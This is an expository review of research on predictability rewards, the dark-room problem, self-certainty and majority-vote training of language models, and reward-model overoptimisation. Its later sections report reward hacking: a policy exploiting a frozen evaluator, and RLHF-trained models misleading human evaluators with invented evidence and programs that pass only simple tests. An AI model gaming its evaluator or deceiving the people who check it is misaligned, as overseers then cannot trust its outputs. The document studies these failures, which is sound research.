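A second method makes predictability part of the goal. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limit how much information a policy may take from its observations. An encoder φ turns each state s into a representation z, from which the policy chooses its action. A model m predicts the next representation, z′, before the agent observes the next state, s′. The modified reward is

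r + λ [ log m(z′|z,a) − log φ(z′|s′) ]

On average, the bracket is minus the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the model's prediction. The agent receives no penalty when the observation only confirms the prediction, and a penalty of λ per bit of extra information when it differs. The algorithm adjusts λ until the average divergence meets a chosen limit.

The agent can reduce this penalty by learning a simpler representation or a better model, or by choosing behaviour that needs less information. Suppose overtaking a lorry earns 6 extra units of reward but requires 4 extra bits. The agent should overtake only if the penalty per bit is less than 1.5 units of reward.

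Eysenbach and colleagues observed this behaviour in two driving simulations that rewarded speed and penalised crashes. Agents with smaller information budgets passed fewer cars when they could overtake by using the oncoming lane, and left larger gaps when overtaking was impossible. An agent used more bits per observation within 15 metres of another car, and the compressed policy avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind. A simulated walking robot took longer steps, because each contact with the ground required many bits.

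Whether the caution on the road is an improvement depends on the target. The researchers changed the reward in the second simulation to encourage aggressive driving, so by that measure a large following distance wastes time. A designer who wanted safe driving but had rewarded only speed might prefer the compressed policy.

### What the information budget buys and costs

Robust Predictable Control (RPC) achieved up to about five times the return of a standard information bottleneck at the same bitrate. The standard method compresses each observation separately, so the agent uses bits even on information it could have predicted. On a two-legged walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, RPC had a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for a bottleneck with recurrent memory and about 530 for versions without memory.

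The compressed policies also coped better with changes that were absent from training. When Eysenbach and colleagues randomly withheld observations, RPC filled in the missing representations from its own predictions. It performed about as well as the alternatives when no observations were missing and better when many were. Deliberate disturbances flipped a four-legged robot over when its policy used three or more bits per observation, but the robot stayed upright when its policy used fewer. Compressed policies adapted better to heavier bodies and more slippery ground. The researchers used much larger changes in mass and friction than earlier studies because ordinary policies already handled small ones.

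Theory gives a reason to expect some of this robustness. If C is the total information cost of an episode in nats, removing all observations lowers the expected return by at most √(C/2) times the highest possible return. When C is 0.02, the loss is at most 10% of that maximum. But with γ at 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing above about 0.02 nats per step. The robustness tests used higher budgets, so the evidence for robustness at those budgets comes from the experiments.

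Tightening the budget cannot raise the best achievable reward on the training task, because every policy that meets the tighter budget also meets the looser one. Eysenbach and colleagues call lower training reward the method's main limitation and think it is probably unavoidable.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) compares RPC with SAC, a standard method with no term for predictability. It also tests a new method, TERL, which rewards predictable actions instead of limiting information about the state. In TERL, a second model predicts each action from the previous action and the representations of the states before and after the predicted action. The policy earns a small bonus when the prediction is accurate. The scores below are averages over 20 runs, with RPC and SAC built on the same code as TERL.

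| Task | SAC | RPC | TERL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1 humanoid, walking | 85 | 26 | 137 |
| Hopper, standing | 683 | 568 | 920 |
| Walker, walking | 962 | 940 | 972 |
| Cheetah, running | 811 | 772 | 842 |
| Humanoid, walking | 317 | 53 | 479 |
| Quadruped, walking | 738 | 842 | 918 |

RPC scored below SAC on five of the six tasks, and lost most of the reward on the two humanoids. TERL had the highest average on every task, although its lead over SAC on the cheetah task was within the margin of error. A policy trained with TERL can use all the information it has about the state as long as its actions follow a regular pattern. Good walking is repetitive, so TERL's preference for regular actions suits the task.

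Much of TERL's lead under disturbance comes from its higher score without disturbance. When You and colleagues halved the robots' mass, TERL kept 75.5% of its original score, RPC 73.7% and SAC 69.7%. Under the strongest observation noise, TERL kept 78.8%, slightly less than RPC's 79.9%.

The predictability bonus was also very small, weighted at 0.00001 on five tasks and 0.0001 on the sixth. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 on the Walker task halved the size of the compressed movement recordings, but that test measured only file size, not reward. You et al. acknowledge that predictable behaviour would be a handicap in tasks such as poker, where an opponent can exploit it.

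### Predictability without a task

Without a task reward, an RPC agent can satisfy its objective by ignoring its observations. A constant representation is perfectly predictable, so it incurs no penalty wherever the agent goes. This is much like posterior collapse. An agent that can't ignore its observations can instead satisfy the objective by finding a place where nothing happens.

Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar possibility, called the dark-room problem, for the free-energy principle. This theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to minimise surprise, which is the negative log-probability of their sensations under their model of the world. Free energy is the ELBO with its sign reversed, and it is an upper bound on surprise. Critics ask why animals explore and play if they could minimise surprise by sitting in a dark,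 unchanging room.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the model as well as the sensations. A dark room has little sensory variety, but it is very surprising to a creature that expects light, food and company. Some animals do expect darkness and live in caves.

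The reply depends on how firmly the expectations are fixed. Suppose a model treats each moment separately and assigns a probability to light and to darkness. The table gives the average surprise in nats.

| Place | Model expects light 90% of the time | Model expects darkness 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark room | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| Outdoors, light 90% of the time | 0.33 | 4.15 |
| Room that is always lit | 0.11 | 4.61 |

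A creature with the first model should leave the dark room, but if it stayed long enough to learn the second model, it would have no reason to leave. Friston answers that evolution supplies expectations that define what counts as surprising. In reinforcement-learning terms, a fixed model turns the log-probability of a sensation into a reward, which restores a target that the agent can't change just by getting used to its surroundings. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly finds that the behaviour that minimises free energy depends on whether the agent has built-in preferences.

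Even with the first model, the permanently lit room is less surprising than the outdoors. Fixed expectations rule out darkness but not monotony, unless they include change. Friston argues that the expectations of evolved models do include change, because those models developed in a changing world. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the search for new experiences as a separate question from the dark room. *The Problems with Prediction* objects that replacing desires with predictions removes the distinction between what is probable for an agent and what is valuable to it. An agent may need that distinction to pursue an outcome that is unlikely but good.

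Thornton, the information theorist, worries that the reply could explain almost any behaviour, since some model would make that behaviour unsurprising. He imagines camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. One expects blobs of colour and does nothing. Another expects neighbouring pixels to contrast, and ends up in a back room looking at a tartan flag. Friston answers that selection would favour the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark, the philosopher, agrees that the dark room doesn't attract creatures like us, but doubts that the principle alone explains where our expectations come from.

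In some environments, minimising surprise produces useful behaviour even without built-in preferences. *SMiRL* (2019) trains agents to prefer states that resemble those already seen in the current episode. An agent can achieve this by doing very little in a stable environment, but in an unstable one it has to bring its surroundings under control and keep them that way. An agent that seeks novelty can simply watch things change. If parts keep arriving at a workbench, for example, the bench stays familiar only if the agent keeps clearing it.

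## Language models rewarded for their own certainty

Some methods for training language models, like agents that only minimise surprise, use no task reward. The model answers a question, usually several times, and is rewarded for being certain or for giving consistent answers. These methods don't need people to supply correct answers, which helps when problems are too hard or too numerous for people to mark. But the model is its own evaluator, so each update changes both its answers and how it scores them.

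### Scoring certainty without an answer key

At each position t in a response, a language model assigns a probability p(t,v) to every token v in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the response has T, three common rewards are:

self-certainty = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/V) Σ_v log[ V p(t,v) ]

entropy reward = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p(t,v) log p(t,v)

majority-vote reward = 1 if the response's final answer is the most frequent among N samples, otherwise 0

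Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's prediction. The entropy reward is the negative average entropy of the predictions. Both rise as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens, but they behave differently near certainty, as a two-token vocabulary shows.

| Token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
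| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | −0.06 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.76 | −0.01 |

The entropy reward can't exceed zero, so it can rise only slightly once a model is almost certain. Self-certainty has no upper limit and keeps rising as the model makes the rejected tokens less probable.

### Early gains from self-certainty

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which trains a model with its self-certainty as the only reward. For each question, the model writes several responses, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more probable. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on 7,500 competition maths problems. The first two tests cover mathematics, and the others cover programming.

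| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics and better in programming, where the trained model began writing out its reasoning before its code. A smaller model improved from 9% to 53% on MATH500, but much of that gain probably came from learning to respond coherently, since before training it had often produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format.

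Zhao and colleagues also tested a fixed evaluator by scoring responses with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to exploit it by appending an already solved problem to each answer. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in the same experiment when the current policy provided the scores.

Intuitor treats self-certainty as a fixed number during each update and uses it only to compare responses to the same question. But self-certainty is also a smooth function of the network's parameters, so training can increase it directly. When Zhao and colleagues did this in another ablation, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Direct optimisation can sharpen the model's predictions on whatever text it writes without improving the text.

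Intuitor itself was sometimes unstable. With the original settings, a seven-billion-parameter model began adding answers to unrelated questions after answering the one it was given, so Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt and lower the learning rate. The main runs with the smaller models lasted only 58 updates.

### Sharpening the initial preference

A much broader study followed from He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Their main theorem concerns the majority vote. Suppose that training maximises the majority-vote reward minus β times the KL divergence from the previous round's policy. The best policy for that round multiplies the probability of every response that gives the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If p is the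 majority answer's share of the probability, its new share is

p e^(1/β) / [ p e^(1/β) + 1 − p ]

By the theorem, if the majority answer stays the same and its share keeps growing, the policy converges to giving only that answer, while the different ways of reaching it keep their original proportions. He et al. call this sharpening and extend the analysis to the other certainty rewards.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. With β = 1 and enough samples to identify the most common answer reliably, each round multiplies the wrong answer's odds by 2.72.

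| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers | Average score minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0.89 |

Disagreement almost disappears while accuracy falls and the evaluator's error grows. If the 40% answer had been right, the same training would have raised accuracy to 93%, and the evaluator's error would have been zero at every stage.

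The example depends on measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy each time. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the probability of the wrong answer would stop at 64%.

To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per update. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 updates. *Co-RL* (2026) proves a similar result for problems with one correct and one incorrect answer. Majority-vote training makes a model more accurate if it is right more than half the time, and less accurate if it is right less than half the time.

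The case for these rewards is that models often prefer the right answer before training. Sharpening then makes the model give its most common answer almost every time, so accuracy on a single attempt rises towards the accuracy of the vote. He and colleagues also trained on 25 individual problems, rewarding the average log-probability of the response's tokens. The model's most likely response went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its correctness did not change, and the model became more certain of what it already preferred.

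### A rise followed by a fall

He and colleagues next trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. On three sets of competition problems, it at first matched or beat a model trained with correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

They tried to prevent this by tuning the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples for five rewards. Some settings delayed the decline, but nearly all eventually led to it. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the data.

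The way the models failed depended on the reward.

| Reward | Failure | Probable reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote or self-certainty | Gradual decline, with no collapse in the first pass | The pressure towards certainty is less direct |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers | Every extra token lowers the probability |
| Entropy reward or average log-probability | Repetitive text | Predictable tokens raise the average |

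Length has a large effect on an answer's probability. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.006. Zhao and colleagues saw similar failures. One of their models, trained with the entropy reward, wrote the same character whatever the prompt, and rewarding the log-probability of the whole response made answers much shorter. In these cases the policy moved to outputs it could predict confidently, but those outputs were useless as answers.

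The outcome also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a general Qwen model trained on science questions collapsed with both majority-vote and self-certainty rewards, and a Llama model trained on maths got worse with both. A Qwen model specialised in maths stayed stable on maths problems with majority-vote rewards, but collapsed after about 200 updates with self-certainty rewards.

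### Certainty up, accuracy down to zero

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Intuitor to train a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Between updates 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on MATH validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between updates 20 and 40, and accuracy again fell to zero.

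A wrong response can score higher on self-certainty than a correct one. In one example, the problem required the divisors of 284. The model calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 out of its list and then repeatedly checked the incomplete list. This response had a self-certainty of 101.6, while an earlier version of the model had solved the problem correctly with a self-certainty of 93.7.

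Lu and colleagues also prove that accuracy can rise and then fall on a single problem. In their example, the first token determines whether the answer is correct, and the text that follows each possible first token has a different, fixed level of certainty. Training on self-certainty gradually shifts probability towards the first tokens followed by more certain text. The last two columns below are calculated from their formula.

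| First token | Certainty of what follows | Initial probability | At peak accuracy | Later in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B (wrong) | Lowest | 80% | 24% | 0.3% |
| C (correct) | Middle | 19% | 52% | 11% |
| W (wrong) | Highest | 1% | 24% | 88% |

The model favoured B before training and almost never gave W, but training ends with W. A stable majority vote can't produce this result, because it always favours the most common answer. The initial preference that self-certainty sharpens can therefore be for a kind of text that is easy for the model to continue, rather than for a particular answer.

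To reduce this problem, Lu and colleagues proposed Selective Internal Feedback (SIF). Intuitor averages certainty over the whole response, so a few very certain passages can offset uncertain ones. SIF instead ranks each response's tokens by certainty and compares responses in ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least certain. Only responses of at least 550 tokens are eligible. One response beats another if it is more certain in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible responses. Training skips questions on which all eligible responses earn the same reward.

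The table gives average accuracy across 12 maths and science tests. For every method except SIF, Lu and colleagues chose the version of the model that did best on validation problems.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Intuitor, best version | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote, best version | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
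| SIF, final version | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| Correct answers, best version | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

SIF did better at the end of training than Intuitor did at its best, and it outperformed training with correct answers on both Qwen models. Simpler changes did not work as well. When Lu and colleagues randomly discarded 10%, 20% or 40% of the responses during Intuitor training, final accuracy on MATH was 0%, 3% and 15%, respectively. When they gave a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses to each question and 0 to the rest, accuracy reached 75.9% and then fell to 6.1%. They ran each of these tests only once.

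SIF's reward still contains no information about correctness. He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run collapsed only after about 1,000 updates, and SIF was trained for just 115, so it may have delayed the decline without preventing it.

### Few problems are safer than many

How soon a model collapses can help predict how much it will gain from ordinary training with correct answers. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority-vote training. Reward accuracy is how often the majority-vote reward matches the reward that the correct answer would give. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 updates. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training, and finding the collapse step took less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

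He et al. describe the measure as needing no correct answers. The training needs none, but reward accuracy, as they define it, can't be calculated without correct answers.

These collapses also go beyond what the sharpening theorem predicts. If every problem converged to its initial majority answer, accuracy would settle at the share of problems whose initial majority was right. For accuracy to fall almost to zero, right majorities must have become wrong. Repeated training on the same problems is unlikely to be the cause, because even the model that lasted longest had trained on only about 6,200 of the 17,000 problems when it collapsed. Training on some problems must have damaged the answers to others.

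As this would suggest, training is more stable on fewer problems. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 updates on sets of different sizes. Sets of 32 or 128 problems gave stable results, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. A set of 40 competition problems, used for both training and testing, did not cause collapse either, and accuracy improved on another competition as well. In the harshest test, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model more certain of those wrong answers, but its accuracy on other problems still improved. They suspect that a small set changes the model only locally and leaves the rest mostly intact. After 600 updates, the policy trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

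*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this in more detail. A model might lean towards "yes" on half of N yes-or-no questions and towards "no" on the other half. Some parameters affect only one question, while others, such as a general bias towards "yes", affect them all. At first, the two halves' training updates to the shared bias cancel out. If chance shifts the bias slightly towards "yes", the updates from the questions that lean towards "yes" become stronger, and the bias grows. This continues as long as most of the questions are undecided. With three samples per question, a question is undecided if the probability of "yes" is between 21% and 79%.

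Each question also sharpens on its own, which eventually takes it out of that range. But every question gets only 1/N of the training signal, so this takes longer in a larger set and gives the shared bias more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / ( λ² ln[ F*/F(a) ] )

Here δ is the size of the initial tilt and λ is how strongly the shared bias affects each question. F(a) is the force that sharpens a question when its log-odds are a, and F* is the maximum of F. With a tilt of 0.01 and λ = 0.2, the formula gives a critical number of about 220 if the model starts with 62% confidence in its preferred answers, and about 2,000 if it starts with 73%. In this simplified setting, a model that starts above 79% confidence never collapses, however many questions there are.

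Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which is strong evidence for the mechanism in that network. However, predictions of exactly which runs would fail were poor. Ding also rewarded variety in the answers across a batch. This stopped the network from drifting towards a single answer, but it then collapsed in another way and lost accuracy.

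### When wrong votes do little harm

Shared parameters can also help training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a wrong majority answer does little damage if it is unrelated to the errors on other problems. Each update combines the changes from hundreds of problems. The useful changes point partly in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to the number of problems. Unrelated errors point in different directions, so their total grows only with the square root of that number.

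Wilson and colleagues measured this by calculating the updates that majority votes and correct answers would produce from the same responses. In five models, the two average updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error. A problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One model's first batch included 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong, but the combined majority-vote update was still expected to improve accuracy on 82% of them.

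In another experiment, randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct-answer rewards left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a consistent rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, ruined it. The share of wrong scores therefore matters less than whether the errors follow a pattern.

This helps to explain why majority-vote training can improve problems on which the majority is wrong, which sharpening alone can't do. It doesn't rule out a later collapse, because Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the errors aligned only at the start of training and after 10 and 20 updates, and a shared error could still grow after that. In their experiments, the majority answer ended up more accurate after training with correct answers than after majority-vote training.

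### Checking answers from outside

A reward can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one only if it uses information that the votes don't contain. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) and *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both list checking answers with external tools as a remedy for wrong majorities. In the example where a wrong answer starts at 40%, a reliable check would reward the correct answer instead, and three rounds of the same training would raise it from 35% to about 92%.

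For many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They asked the model to judge whether its own expression reached the target, and used this judgement as the reward. Accuracy rose well above the level reached with a certainty reward. At around update 200, the policy began to exploit the checker and reward accuracy fell. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50% while the true success rate kept rising.

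He and colleagues classify this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether an answer is right. But in their experiment the model did the checking itself, so the result depended on how well it followed instructions. A base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Running the arithmetic in a program would remove this dependence.

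Certainty can still be useful alongside a reliable check of correctness. *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added a small certainty term to a correctness reward. The term rewards certainty on problems where more than 60% of the model's attempts are correct and penalises it where fewer are. (The printed formula would do the reverse, apparently because of a sign error.) Compared with the correctness reward alone, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on one year's AIME competition problems and by 1.3 on the next year's. Always rewarding or always penalising certainty worked less well.

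## Training against a fixed reward model or human judge

When a policy scores its own certainty, each update also changes the evaluator. More often, the evaluator is a separate reward model or a person and stays the same while the policy trains. When this evaluator overrates a response, the error adds to the policy's objective, whereas an autoencoder's gap subtracts from its own. We would therefore expect training to increase the error.

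### Measuring error on the policy's current outputs

Researchers measure the error at a given point in training by sampling responses from the policy at that point and scoring them with both the evaluator and a more trustworthy measure, such as an answer key, a careful human assessment or a larger reward model not used in training. The error is the average difference between the two scores. Researchers have to repeat the measurement with new samples because the policy keeps changing.

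Developers more often report an evaluator's benchmark accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. The pairs are fixed, so a fixed evaluator's accuracy on them stays the same during training, however much the policy changes.

Suppose an evaluator scores every answer correctly except one kind, which is worth 0 but gets the top score of 2. If the starting policy gives such answers 1% of the time, the average error is 0.02. About 2% of pairs drawn from its outputs contain such an answer, so the evaluator ranks at least 98% of pairs correctly. Once the policy learns to give these answers 90% of the time, the average error rises to 1.8, but the evaluator still ranks at least 98% of the original pairs correctly.

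### Gold scores and proxy scores

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the true quality of a response. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels, and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

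They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The proxy score kept rising, eventually roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between the two scores widened. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

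Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gain in gold score is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score:

Var(gold) / [ Var(gold) + Var(noise) ]

When the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so the error grows but quality never declines. The decline Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from a different kind of noise or from errors that become more harmful as the policy moves away from familiar responses.

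Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the difference between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, though this result may depend on the experimental settings.

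*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons as the gold measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should move for a given number of human comparisons, since the peak's location must depend on how much data was used to train the proxy.

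### Human evaluators who became less accurate

A gold model can't show whether people would notice the decline. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to assess a model's responses from before and after training, without telling them which were which. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

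The policies weren't trained on these people's judgements. For question answering, the reward came from a model of human judgements that was either specific to the task or based on general preferences. For programming, the policy got a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
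| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so nearly all of the rise in approval came from evaluators making more errors. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

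On the question-answering task, evaluators also marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. The payment scheme discouraged people from reporting 50% confidence, so these ratings are not true probabilities. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the original model's program.

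As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to the question-answering results. They found that the training code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise the score.

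Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the shortened passages explain most of the missing improvement, but they don't alone explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

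Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was limited by design, because real evaluators often can't check everything. The original study is still good evidence that people can become less accurate when a policy trains on a reward that can't distinguish true answers from false ones, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens when the reward can.

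### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

A reward model's training data can make it better at judging one policy's responses and worse at judging those of other policies. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward models differed in how many of their training prompts came with pairs of responses from that policy. The remaining prompts came with pairs from a public dataset. A stronger reward model labeled all the pairs and served as the true reward.

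| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset | Reward variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

The reward model with the best accuracy on the public dataset was the worst at ranking the responses it would score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises while the true quality of its responses falls.

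Reward variance measures how widely scores differ among the policy's responses to the same prompt, not how certain the evaluator is of any one score. If the variance is low, the policy gets little indication of which responses to prefer and learns slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this minimum.

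Accuracy alone therefore can't identify the best reward model. Razin and colleagues compressed the true reward so that it still ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. True quality rose much more slowly with this reward than with less accurate ones. Across the rewards they tested, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. A reward model with high variance can still be inaccurate, however. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match.

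Ordinary accuracy also counts all wrong rankings equally. Shang and colleagues tested versions that give less weight to harmless ones. For example, if an evaluator wrongly scores an answer below the policy's starting average, the mistake usually does little damage, because training makes that answer rarer. These measures typically predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. In their analysis, the guarantee that errors on rare answers don't matter requires those answers to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

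### A judge's rating rises while the gold rating falls

Recent reward models are often language models that compare two responses and write a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on creative writing. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes for stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used its verdicts to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each policy wrote two new stories per prompt, and training raised the probability of the one the judge preferred.

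The researchers rated successive versions of each policy on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In one run, the policy and the judge both had four billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 after 320 updates, then fell to 501 by update 460. Over the same period, its rating from the judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

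The gold ratings and the judge's ratings are on separate scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. But each set implies a probability that a story from the later version would beat one from the earlier version. That probability is about 15% under the gold ratings and about 72% under the judge's.

Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons, and those policies' ratings fell less after the peak, by an average of 60 points compared with 130. Training a judge for too long could also make the resulting policy worse, even when the judge became more accurate. A judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

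With reasoning judges of a fixed size, the largest policy peaked after about 130 updates, well before the smaller ones. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size, because they compared policies at equal distances from their starting points rather than after equal numbers of updates.

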